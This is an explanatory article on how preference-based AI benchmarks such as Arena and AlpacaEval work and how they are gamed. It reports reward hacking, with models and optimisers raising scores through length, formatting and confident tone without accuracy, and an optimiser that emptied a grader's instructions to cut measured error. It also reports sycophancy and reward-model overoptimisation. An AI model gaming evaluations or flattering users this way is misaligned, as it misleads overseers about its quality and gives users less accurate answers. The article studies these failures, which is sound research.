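# How Preference-Based AI Benchmarks Are Gamed, and What That Means for Alignment Goals Built on Preferences

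## How preferences train and rank AI models

Preference-based evaluation measures AI systems by comparing their answers. A judge, either a person or another AI system, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and many such choices are combined into a score. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use these choices during training to adjust a model so that it produces more of the kind of answer that judges prefer. Public benchmarks then rank the finished models using similar choices. A preference signal is a record of which of two answers a judge preferred, or a score computed from many such records.

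Preference comparisons address the limits of older benchmarks, which check a model's answers against a key, as in a multiple-choice exam. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) objected in *Chatbot Arena* that such tests leave out open-ended requests, that fixed questions leak into training data over time, and that many complex tasks have no answer key. A letter of condolence, for example, has no single correct version. They asked people to compare answers instead of grading them because it is hard to hold thousands of strangers to one marking scale and fairly easy to ask which of two answers they like better. Their leaderboard was first called Chatbot Arena, then LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026.

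### From a vote to a rating

A visitor to Arena types a prompt of any kind. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking. The basic ranking uses only the two models' names and the outcome of each comparison, or "battle", so it does not record whether the visitor chose an answer because it was correct or because it was friendlier.

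The next step is to turn wins and losses into a ranking. Simply counting each model's wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. If a and b are the ratings of models A and B on the scale that Arena borrows from chess, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a) / 400))

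For a 100-point lead, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 is about 0.64, so the higher-rated model should win about 64% of battles between the two. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that then ran the site, reports a 99-point gap between GPT-4-Turbo (1217) and Claude-2.1 (1118). A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

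A small lead barely changes the odds of winning any single battle. A ten-point lead corresponds to a win rate of just over 51%. A model that is level with its rival gains about ten points by turning three losses in every two hundred battles into wins. If voters care even slightly about how answers look or sound, a modest change in style is enough to produce a shift of that size.

Only the difference between two models' ratings is meaningful, and it predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other. Arena multiplies the fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1000 so that the numbers resemble chess ratings, a step it describes as cosmetic. A rating of 1200 therefore doesn't measure a model's quality on its own.

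A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Each vote adds a penalty of −ln p, where p is the result's probability under the current ratings, and the best ratings have the smallest total penalty. If a model had a 64% chance of winning, the penalty is 0.45 if it won and 1.02 if it lost. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Chiang and colleagues also gave less weight to votes on pairs that the site showed often, so that its choice of match-ups would not skew the ratings, and they computed a margin of error for every rating. In their ranking, a model's place is one plus the number of models whose whole margin lies above its own, so models too close to separate can share a place.

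Until December 2023 the site used the Elo system from chess, which updates both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who improve and decline. LMSYS reasoned that most chatbot versions stay the same after release. Because the site also holds the full history of battles, it could fit all the ratings at once and ignore the order of play.

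Giving each model a single score implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This lets the site rank two models that voters have never compared directly, but people's preferences may not follow this rule. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a statistical study of Arena's votes, cites evidence that they break it. On the same data, though, more complex statistical models that allow for circular results, as in rock-paper-scissors, predicted new votes hardly any better. The single score therefore seems to summarize voters' preferences adequately, but refining the formula cannot show whether those preferences track quality.

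### From a vote to a trained model

Developers can also use the same kind of record to train a model. Each record contains a prompt, two answers and a note of which answer the judge preferred, and training usually requires many thousands of them. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the common ways of using such records.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, usually a language model modified to read a prompt and an answer and return a single score. Training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's, typically using the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the constant e in place of 10. Scores of 3 and 2, for example, amount to a prediction that a judge would choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Unlike Arena, which rates whole models, a reward model scores individual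 answers, including answers that no person has ever read.

Developers build a reward model so that it can score answers during training far more often than people could vote on them. The chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers and its scores are least reliable outside that range.

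Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. For each answer, it divides the probability that the chatbot currently assigns by the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model assigns. The logarithm of this ratio, times a constant, serves as the reward. Training raises this reward for preferred answers relative to rejected ones. This is simpler than using a separate reward model, but the training goal still comes entirely from the recorded choices.

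Human judgments are slow and expensive, so in another variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model supplies the preferences. The instruction to the model can be very short. Li and colleagues showed a model two responses, asked which one better addressed the user's query, and read off the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B". They repeated each question with the order reversed and averaged the results, because LLMs tend to favor the answer in a particular position. The result has the same form as a human vote, and the rest of the training can proceed as before.

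### Three benchmarks

Much of the research on gaming preference scores concerns three benchmarks, and they differ in how much a developer can know in advance.

AlpacaEval 2.0 consists of 805 fixed prompts. The model under test answers each one, and an LLM judge compares its answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, wrote the reference answers and is also the judge. The score is a win rate from 0 to 100, where 50 means the judge rates the model level with the reference. Developers can look up the prompts, the reference answers and the judge's identity before submitting.

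MT-Bench has 80 conversations of two rounds each, a question and then a follow-up. In its usual form, GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10, and the benchmark reports the average. The judge doesn't compare two answers, but its grade is still an overall opinion and open to the same pressures. LLM judges are attractive because they are cheap. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes LLM judging as a scalable way to approximate human preferences that would otherwise be very expensive to collect.

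Arena uses live human votes on prompts that visitors write themselves, so developers cannot memorise the test. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, with 77% of the conversations in English. With that many voters, no single judge's quirks decide the outcome, but developers can still learn the tastes that voters share.

### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Arena, quotes both. Later writers have distinguished several ways the collapse can happen, but Goodhart's version already contains the two things to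 look for, a regularity and some pressure on it.

Chiang and colleagues compared crowd votes with the judgments of expert raters and found that they agreed well. This shows that, among the answers models were giving in 2023, the ones people preferred also tended to be the ones experts thought better. It cannot show that the agreement continues once developers select and train models to win votes.

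Preferences are both the goal of training and the standard of evaluation, so the same bias can affect both. Suppose judges mildly prefer long answers, regardless of content. Training on their choices makes a model's answers longer. A benchmark whose judges share this preference then records an improvement, which gives the developer good reason to think the training worked. The score can't reveal the bias because the bias raises it. Only a different kind of test, such as a fact check, would show that nothing else had improved.

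Training and ranking also share data and tools. Arena shares conversations, with identifying details removed, with the companies whose models it ranks. When Singh and colleagues added Arena data to a model's training mix, its win rate on a test set of Arena-style prompts more than doubled, while its results on other tasks improved little. Some of that gain may be real progress on what Arena's users ask for, but the small improvement elsewhere suggests that the progress was narrow. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) announces a ranking, introduced in July 2026, in which reward models built from millions of its users' votes replace the voters. Developers use the same kind of reward model as a training target.

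### What a high rank is worth

Arena began in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a company. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, reported that by mid-2026 it had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and over 10 million visitors a month. Annualized revenue (roughly, the current rate of income extended over a year) had passed $100 million, up from $30 million in December 2025. Investors added $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The valuation in January had been $1.7 billion.

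Arena's revenue comes largely from the kind of company it ranks. It sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. In a January funding announcement, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models, including for "user preferences". Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that customers pay by consumption, so Arena earns more when they evaluate more. Votes still determine the ratings, and LMArena has published the code that computes them. But customers are buying detailed information about how their models perform with Arena's users, and a developer would need the same information to tailor a model to the voters.

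Developers care about their rankings. Singh and colleagues note that a Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on November 20, and another Google model took the lead a day later. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek submit models before and after release, according to Endeavor, a network that supports entrepreneurs. Before release, the models appear under codenames, and a score appears on the public leaderboard only if the model meets Arena's requirements and the developer's own criteria for release. A developer can therefore test several variants on voters before deciding which to publish, as Meta did before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025.

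## What people and language models reward when they compare answers

A developer who wants to win votes needs to know what voters reward, but a vote doesn't show why an answer won. Researchers can still look for patterns across thousands of votes, such as how often the longer answer wins, and estimate how much each pattern counts. The results are averages over many people and prompts, so they may not explain any single choice.

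Li and colleagues made the most detailed study of this kind. They drew about 5,200 pairs of answers from real Arena conversations, leaving out ties and conversations of more than one round. The sample covered ten kinds of task, from exam questions to chitchat, and a separate group of unsafe requests. The data already included human votes, and they had 32 language models choose between the same pairs.

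### Taking a vote apart

To describe how the two answers in each pair differ, Li and colleagues defined 29 properties. Most, such as clarity, friendliness, length, good formatting and admitting limits, apply to any answer. Five, such as supporting an opinion the user has expressed, apply only to certain prompts. The last three are counts of minor, moderate and severe errors, where a severe error makes the whole answer wrong. GPT-4-Turbo rated both answers from 0 to 3 on most properties and listed their errors, using a reference answer it had written. Length was measured by word count.

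The researchers then reduced each pair of ratings to +1 if answer A had more of the property, −1 if B had more, and 0 if they were equal. For errors, +1 meant A had fewer.

In one example, a user wanted a day's itinerary for Paris with vegan meals and no museums. Answer A was 102 words long and had one moderate error, a restaurant not known for vegan food. Answer B was 346 words long, included a museum and invented a vegan bakery. A therefore gets +1 on all three error counts, on clarity and on meeting the user's constraints, and −1 on length and richness of information. The user chose A. One vote can't show which difference decided the choice, but thousands of votes with different combinations of +1 and −1 can give an estimate of how much each difference matters.

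The estimate comes from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options:

P(A wins) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉)

Each φ is the +1, 0 or −1 for one property, and each α is a weight estimated by the regression. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the total into a probability. Arena's ratings use the same function, applied to whole models instead of properties of answers. Li and colleagues used Bayesian regression, starting from the assumption that every weight is probably close to zero and moving each one away from zero only as far as the votes justified. They fitted separate weights for each judge and each kind of task.

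When A is better on one property and equal on the rest, the sum is just that property's weight, α, so σ(α) is the chance that A wins. The researchers call this chance the degree of preference. A value of 50% means indifference, and a lower value means dislike. Using all 29 properties, the fitted models predicted 78% of the human choices and 87% of GPT-4-Turbo's.

### Errors, admissions and agreement

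People turned out to be fairly tolerant of mistakes. Averaged over all the kinds of task, the degrees of preference for having fewer errors were:

| Fewer errors of this kind | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 62.9% | 76.2% |
| Moderate | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Minor | 49.0% | 50.1% |

An answer with fewer severe errors than its rival, but otherwise equal to it, would still lose more than a third of human votes. Because the weights add up, several small advantages can also cancel a large one. If an answer contains a severe error but leads on two stylistic properties, each with a degree of preference of 57%, people would slightly favour it. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the answer would need five such advantages to outweigh the error.

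People also marked answers down for admitting limits, especially in casual conversation and in reply to unsafe requests. They may partly have been annoyed at getting no help. "Admitting limits" here includes statements such as "I cannot do something", so it combines refusals with honesty about what a model knows.

When a prompt expressed an opinion, people most rewarded answers that supported it. This suggests a taste for sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Two things weaken this evidence. GPT-4-Turbo recorded the wish for vegan meals in the Paris example as a "stance", although a good answer should respect such a wish, and only 388 prompts contained a stance at all. Stronger evidence comes from prompts that contained a mistake or a bias. GPT-4-Turbo rewarded answers for correcting it above everything else, while correction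 was not among the three properties people rewarded most.

Preferences also varied by task. For exam questions, people most wanted answers without severe errors, followed by step-by-step working and an authoritative tone. For creative writing, both people and GPT-4-Turbo valued novelty most. In casual conversation, people valued length most, ahead of friendliness. The most worrying ranking was for code, where people put novelty, rich information and length at the top, while GPT-4-Turbo put the absence of severe errors first. Arena visitors may not have run the code before voting.

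### How far to trust the weights

GPT-4-Turbo both judged the answers and labelled their properties in this study. It probably missed the same errors in both roles, so its choices will match its labels better than a person's would. The gap between 62.9% and 76.2% therefore likely overstates how much more errors affect its choices than people's. Four of the researchers checked a sample of 50 pairs and agreed with 93% of the general ratings and 85% of the listed errors, which makes the labels usable but doesn't remove this bias.

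Rare properties are also hard to assess, because the regression leaves a property's weight near zero when few votes provide evidence about it. The average answer had 0.23 minor errors and 0.59 severe ones, and scored 2.90 out of 3 for harmlessness. Minor errors and harmlessness may look unimportant partly because the answers seldom differed on them.

The formula also assumes that each property has its own separate effect, but in real judgments, good formatting might help a correct answer and do nothing for one that misses the point. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) proved that when judgments involve thresholds or interactions, fitting a simple weighted sum to them can put two criteria in the wrong order of importance if some combinations of scores are much more common than others. Their more flexible method assumes only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers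 the overall rating. On hotel reviews, it came closer to the raters' underlying preferences, but the gain was modest compared with the noise in the ratings. A simple model can therefore predict votes quite well and still be wrong about the reasons for them, so Li and colleagues' large effects are safer to rely on than the exact order of the small ones.

Their data is also old, covering single exchanges with models from 2023, many of which made frequent mistakes. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on 10,000 English conversations from Arena in mid-2024, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the labeller. The measure runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means a trait has no connection with winning. Structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16) were most strongly associated with winning, ahead of factual correctness (0.11) and confident statements (0.10).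 Conciseness (−0.09), admitting limits or uncertainty (−0.05) and refusing to answer (−0.05) were associated with losing.

These effects are small. If every pair had differed in formatting, a score of 0.17 would mean that the better-structured answer won 58.5% of the time. They are also correlations that don't control for other traits, so some of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for the extra content in longer answers. Still, voters again rewarded length and penalised admissions of uncertainty, even with a different labeller, newer models and a different calculation. Preferences about tone are less consistent. Li and colleagues found that politeness ranked near the bottom of people's preferences in casual conversation, while Findeis and colleagues found that people discussing controversial topics in another dataset favoured more polite and less casual language.

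### Errors that people do not notice

Voters may give errors little weight because they notice them and forgive them, or because they don't notice them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found evidence for the second explanation. They asked one group of online workers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly written by language models, and a separate group to rate the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. They then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misstatements of information in the prompt lowered it much less.

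In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or assertively, then carefully checked some of the answers themselves. The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded confident. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

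Assertive answers also got higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. It is unclear whether assertiveness caused the higher ratings, since good answers may also sound more confident. But if a confident tone makes judges miss errors, a model can get higher ratings by sounding more confident without being more accurate.

Even when people are asked directly about accuracy, their general impression of an answer can affect their judgment. Hosking and colleagues tested this by including answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Those answers deserved low marks for relevance, but the mismatch didn't change whether their facts were true. The workers still marked them down for factual errors.

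### A small number of reasons, weighed differently

Fewer than 29 properties may be enough. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used a language model to propose the reasons for people's choices instead of fixing them in advance. The researchers showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 18,319 Arena votes and asked what might explain each choice. It produced 4,469 distinct reasons. The researchers then merged similar reasons and dropped any group that appeared in less than 1% of the votes, which left 21 categories covering more than 89% of the original reasons. Clarity appeared in 48% of votes, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%.

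To check the results, the researchers showed 50 people the answers and the winner and asked them to choose among possible reasons for the win. They selected GPT-4o's suggestion more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" only about 8% of the time. These people had not cast the original votes, so their choices show that the reasons sound plausible to an onlooker, but not that they influenced the original voters.

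Even so, a single ranking hides differences between the categories. When Vodrahalli and colleagues ranked models using only the votes they had tagged with conciseness, GPT-3.5 came first and GPT-4, the overall leader, came third.

Judges may disagree because they give different weight to much the same reasons. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 21 LLM judges, 87 attributes and 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge picked an overall winner and, separately, which answer had more of each attribute. The analysis of agreement excluded two judges that were badly swayed by the order of the answers. When two of the remaining 19 picked different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. On one pair of home-workout plans, the judges split 8 to 11 over the winner, yet all 19 found the same plan more specific. Seven people who rated 21 disputed cases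 also agreed more on attributes (93%) than on the winner (58%).

When two judges chose different winners, they agreed about harmfulness 92% of the time but about factual accuracy only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. So judges disagree sometimes about facts and sometimes about priorities. The weights Cao and colleagues estimated were stable for each judge but differed between judges. One Google model, Gemma-3-27B, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Anyone who knows which judge will mark a test can work out which trade-offs that judge will reward, and Li and colleagues used their own judge profiles to raise benchmark scores.

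A model's priorities can also differ between judging answers and writing them. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) ranked up to 13 factors by their influence on people and on eight language models. When the models judged answers, their rankings were close to the human one, with a correlation of 0.822 for the best model. The researchers also asked the models to write answers that would deserve each score from 1 to 5, and looked at what changed as the score rose. In this task, the best correlation with the human ranking was 0.289. In GPT-4o's summaries, a higher intended score almost always meant a longer text, while people cared most about whether a summary kept the intent and formality of the original. Deliberately writing a low-scoring answer is an artificial task, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. But the result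 suggests that a model can judge much as people do and still pad its own answers.

### Where automatic judges exaggerate human tastes

Developers use LLM judges and reward models as substitutes for people, so it matters whether these models copy human preferences or exaggerate them. Findeis and colleagues compared experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo on the same 10,000 pairs. All three favoured longer answers, and the link between length and preference was weakest for experts (0.30 and 0.32 in two samples), stronger for non-experts (0.37 in both) and strongest for GPT-4-Turbo (0.38). The same order held for structured formatting. The researchers suggest that less expert judges may rely on simpler rules of thumb.

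*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, because natural answers differ in many ways at once. A language model rewrote answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as constant as possible. For each feature, the paper compared the choices of four reward models and three LLM judges with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39% of cases.

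The disagreement varied a great deal by feature:

- **Lists.** Reward models liked list formatting about as much as people did, and went against the human majority only about 15% of the time.
- **Jargon and vagueness.** Reward models disagreed with people more than half the time, because they chose the jargon-filled or vague version much more often.
- **Flattery.** LLM judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of cases and people in about 50%. Reward models stayed close to the human rate.
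- **Length.** Both kinds of automatic judge often disagreed with people about padded answers, and with LLM judges this was one of the two largest gaps.

People's indifference to flattery here need not contradict Li and colleagues' finding about opinions, because the two studies measured different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues added open praise, such as telling users that their question was insightful. Readers can recognize that as flattery more easily than they can an answer that agrees with them without praising them.

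The training data partly explains the exaggeration. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the collection used to train all four reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators preferred that answer 54.4% of the time. This preference was slight, but the trained models strongly favored jargon. The preference labels don't record whether annotators liked the technical terms or the expertise that often comes with them, and the terms are easier for a reward model to detect.

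The researchers then trained the reward models further on examples in which the jargon-filled, vague or otherwise distorted answer was always marked as worse. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because the models agreed with people more often about jargon and vagueness. Disagreement rose slightly for flattery and lists. The models had not favored these more than people did, and the extra training made them favor these too little.

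### Whether voters could explain their choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives grounds for doubting that asking voters would recover the missing reasons. The study uses choice blindness, a method from psychology in which an experimenter secretly swaps what a person chose and checks whether the person notices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices on a following page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected.

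Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Many defended the answer they had rejected. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the rejected answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of what decided a vote. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because a person can have a good reason for a choice and forget it a minute later. The swaps were also hard to catch, since people saw one unfamiliar text with nothing to compare it to. Some may have noticed and kept quiet. In total, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including those who mentioned them only in a final questionnaire.

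Wu also told fifteen language models, without pressuring them, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine of them almost always objected, but some relied on rereading their earlier reasoning. When that reasoning was removed, the share of false statements that DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5% to 52%.

To test how unstable choices would affect training, Wu flipped some of the labels in a public preference dataset and trained reward models on it. Flipping 10% lowered a small model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop that a developer could easily miss. When half the labels were flipped at random, they carried no information about quality, but longer answers still tended to get higher scores.

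## Why a score built from average preferences can rise without quality rising

Voters' tolerance of errors would do little harm if nobody acted on it. It matters because developers train models on votes and compete to win them. The argument that this can separate score from quality has four premises:

1. A vote reflects several properties of an answer at once but records only which answer won.
2. Properties that are hard to check, such as factual accuracy, affect votes less than they affect quality.
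3. Some other properties that win votes, such as headings, length and a confident tone, cost little to produce.
4. Training, like a developer competing for rank, tends towards whatever raises the score most easily.

If all four hold, a model's score can rise while its answers become no more accurate, or even less accurate. But where correcting mistakes is the easiest way to win votes, the pressure to win them makes answers better.

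The weights that Li and colleagues estimated from Arena votes support the claim about errors. Adding formatting also takes less effort than getting facts right, since telling a model to use headings takes one sentence, while finding out whether a restaurant serves vegan food takes research.

Optimisation can raise a score without improving quality even when nobody intends it to. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a working system in which one language model graded software from 1 to 5 and another kept rewriting the grader's instructions to bring its grades closer to reference scores based on experts' ratings. One rewrite replaced all the criteria with a placeholder. The grader's replies then contained no grades, so the software recorded a default of 3 for everything. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the earlier 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96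 to 0.92, and the system kept the empty instructions. Wahi concludes that the loop optimises towards the evaluator's errors instead of averaging them out. This was a software fault rather than a matter of taste, but it shows that a search for higher scores can exploit a flaw without any understanding of it.

### What an error costs in votes

Li and colleagues' weights are additive, so they allow a rough calculation of the trade-off. Suppose, for illustration, that a stylistic advantage such as tidier formatting wins 55% of votes when everything else is equal. Its weight is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. On the same scale, having fewer severe errors has an average weight across tasks of 0.53 for human voters and 1.16 for GPT-4-Turbo.

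Now take an answer with a severe error and a rival that is equal in every other way but has no such error. The developer can add three stylistic advantages, correct the error, or do both. The answer's chances of winning are then:

| Change to the answer | Human voter | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 24% |
| Add three stylistic advantages | 52% | 36% |
| Correct the error | 50% | 50% |
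| Do both | 65% | 65% |

With human voters, the style changes raise the score slightly more than the correction does, and they probably take less effort. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the correction raises the score about twice as much as the style changes do. A stricter judge therefore increases the gain from accuracy, but style changes still raise the score.

The last row shows that a model with these three advantages in every battle would win 65% of the time against equally accurate rivals. On Arena's scale, that is a lead of about 105 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-2.1 in late 2023. The lead would disappear once the rivals adopted the same style, since the formula counts only differences between answers. Votes would then depend on accuracy again, unless the models kept outdoing each other on a property with no natural limit, such as length.

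### Effort follows the measure

Economists have studied the same problem in employment. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that workers with several tasks shift effort from the hard-to-measure ones to the easy-to-measure ones. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI training.

In this version an AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The developer gives each quality a true weight w, and the evaluation gives each measured quality a weight r. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the system's behaviour follows the evaluation and not the developer's real aims. The weights that govern its behaviour are then

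measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w
unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

Suppose two qualities, polish and accuracy, matter equally (w = 1), but the evaluation measures only polish (r = 1). Let λ be 0.5, and let the amount of each quality be the square root of the effort spent on it, so that extra effort has diminishing returns. True value is highest when effort is split evenly, but the system spends 80% on polish and 20% on accuracy. Its score is 26% higher than with an even split, and its true value is 5% lower.

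The model also covers qualities that an evaluation measures but weights too lightly. Wang and Huang prove that, if all qualities are equally easy to produce, a measured quality gets too little effort whenever r is smaller than w. Avoiding severe errors is one such quality in human voting, because voters penalise those errors only mildly. Unlike an employer, an AI developer can often calculate directly how a reward model's score responds to each property, and so predict which qualities training will neglect. Anyone trying to exploit the reward model can use the same calculation.

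Wang and Huang's proof compares the system with an ideal division of the same effort, not with the system before training. A more capable model could improve on both qualities and still neglect accuracy relative to the ideal. Weights closer to the developer's true ones would also shrink the loss. The proof therefore supports a narrower claim than their statement that reward hacking, their term for gaming the evaluation, is a structural result and not a correctable bug.

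### Four versions of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the failures the law covers into four kinds, which often occur together.

**Regressional Goodhart** comes from noise. If a score equals quality plus random error, the answers with the highest scores tend to be both good and lucky. Suppose a reward model picks the best of a hundred drafts. When quality and error both follow a bell curve, the share of the winner's lead that reflects real quality is, on average,

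variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If quality and the noise in the score have equal variance, half of the lead is luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, compares this to choosing a basketball team by height alone. This kind of noise makes an improvement look larger than it is, but it cannot make quality fall.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimisation produces answers unlike the ones people used to build the measure. Among ordinary answers of 50 to 300 words, the longer ones may really be better. A reward model trained on those answers can learn that longer is always better and give its highest scores to 3,000-word answers, even though no voter has compared answers that long.

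**Causal Goodhart** occurs when a property correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Experts use technical terms, so answers with technical terms may be better on average, but adding the terms to a poor answer adds no expertise. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher changing students' grades, which doesn't help them learn.

**Adversarial Goodhart** requires someone who responds to the measure with aims that differ from those of the people who set it. In the standard example, which may be a legend, a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. A developer who studies what voters like in order to rank highly is in a similar position.

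A remedy for one kind of failure may not work for another. A statistician can correct for noise by discounting high scores. Correcting for extreme answers requires new votes on those answers, and correcting for misleading correlations requires experiments that change one property at a time. None of these remedies solves the adversarial case, because each correction gives the developer a new measure to study.

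### The rise and fall of true quality

Optimising a flawed score often helps at first and does harm later. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a rare answer can cause this with a small example. A chatbot has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious score unrelated to acceptability.

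Suppose the spurious score is 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the others. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer has the highest reward. Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a lower λ means stronger optimisation.

| | Share of the rare answer | Average reward | Average acceptability |
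|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Moderate optimisation (λ = 0.1) | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Hard optimisation (λ = 0.02) | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

As optimisation gets stronger, it first mostly replaces the middling answer with the good one, then replaces the good answer with the bad one, and the reward rises throughout. A developer who checked the reward on the original answers would have found it fairly reliable, because the overrated bad answer was so rare among them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the general point that a reward model can be accurate on average while optimisation concentrates on the answers the model most overrates.

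*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models. Collecting enough human votes would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, then optimised a chatbot against each proxy. They could check the gold score at every stage of the optimisation.

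They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the researchers keep the one the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. For both, the researchers used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to measure how far the resulting behaviour had moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n it is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.19 for the better of two answers and about 5.9 for the best of a thousand.

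With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed two simple formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly it wears off, and both depend on the proxy. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, which is equivalent to choosing the best of about 150 answers. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula on values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

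Larger proxies and more labels delayed the decline and made it milder. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger chatbot started with better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since noise alone would have left the gold score rising. Penalizing drift during reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping training earlier and didn't improve the best gold score available at a given distance, though they warned this might depend on the training settings.

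### What later work has changed

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models and ran most of their reinforcement learning without a drift penalty. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic design with newer open models and a standard penalty. They trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families against proxies built from the same families. Two larger reward models supplied the gold score. This time the gold score rose and then levelled off, later dropping by at most 0.1 standard deviations.

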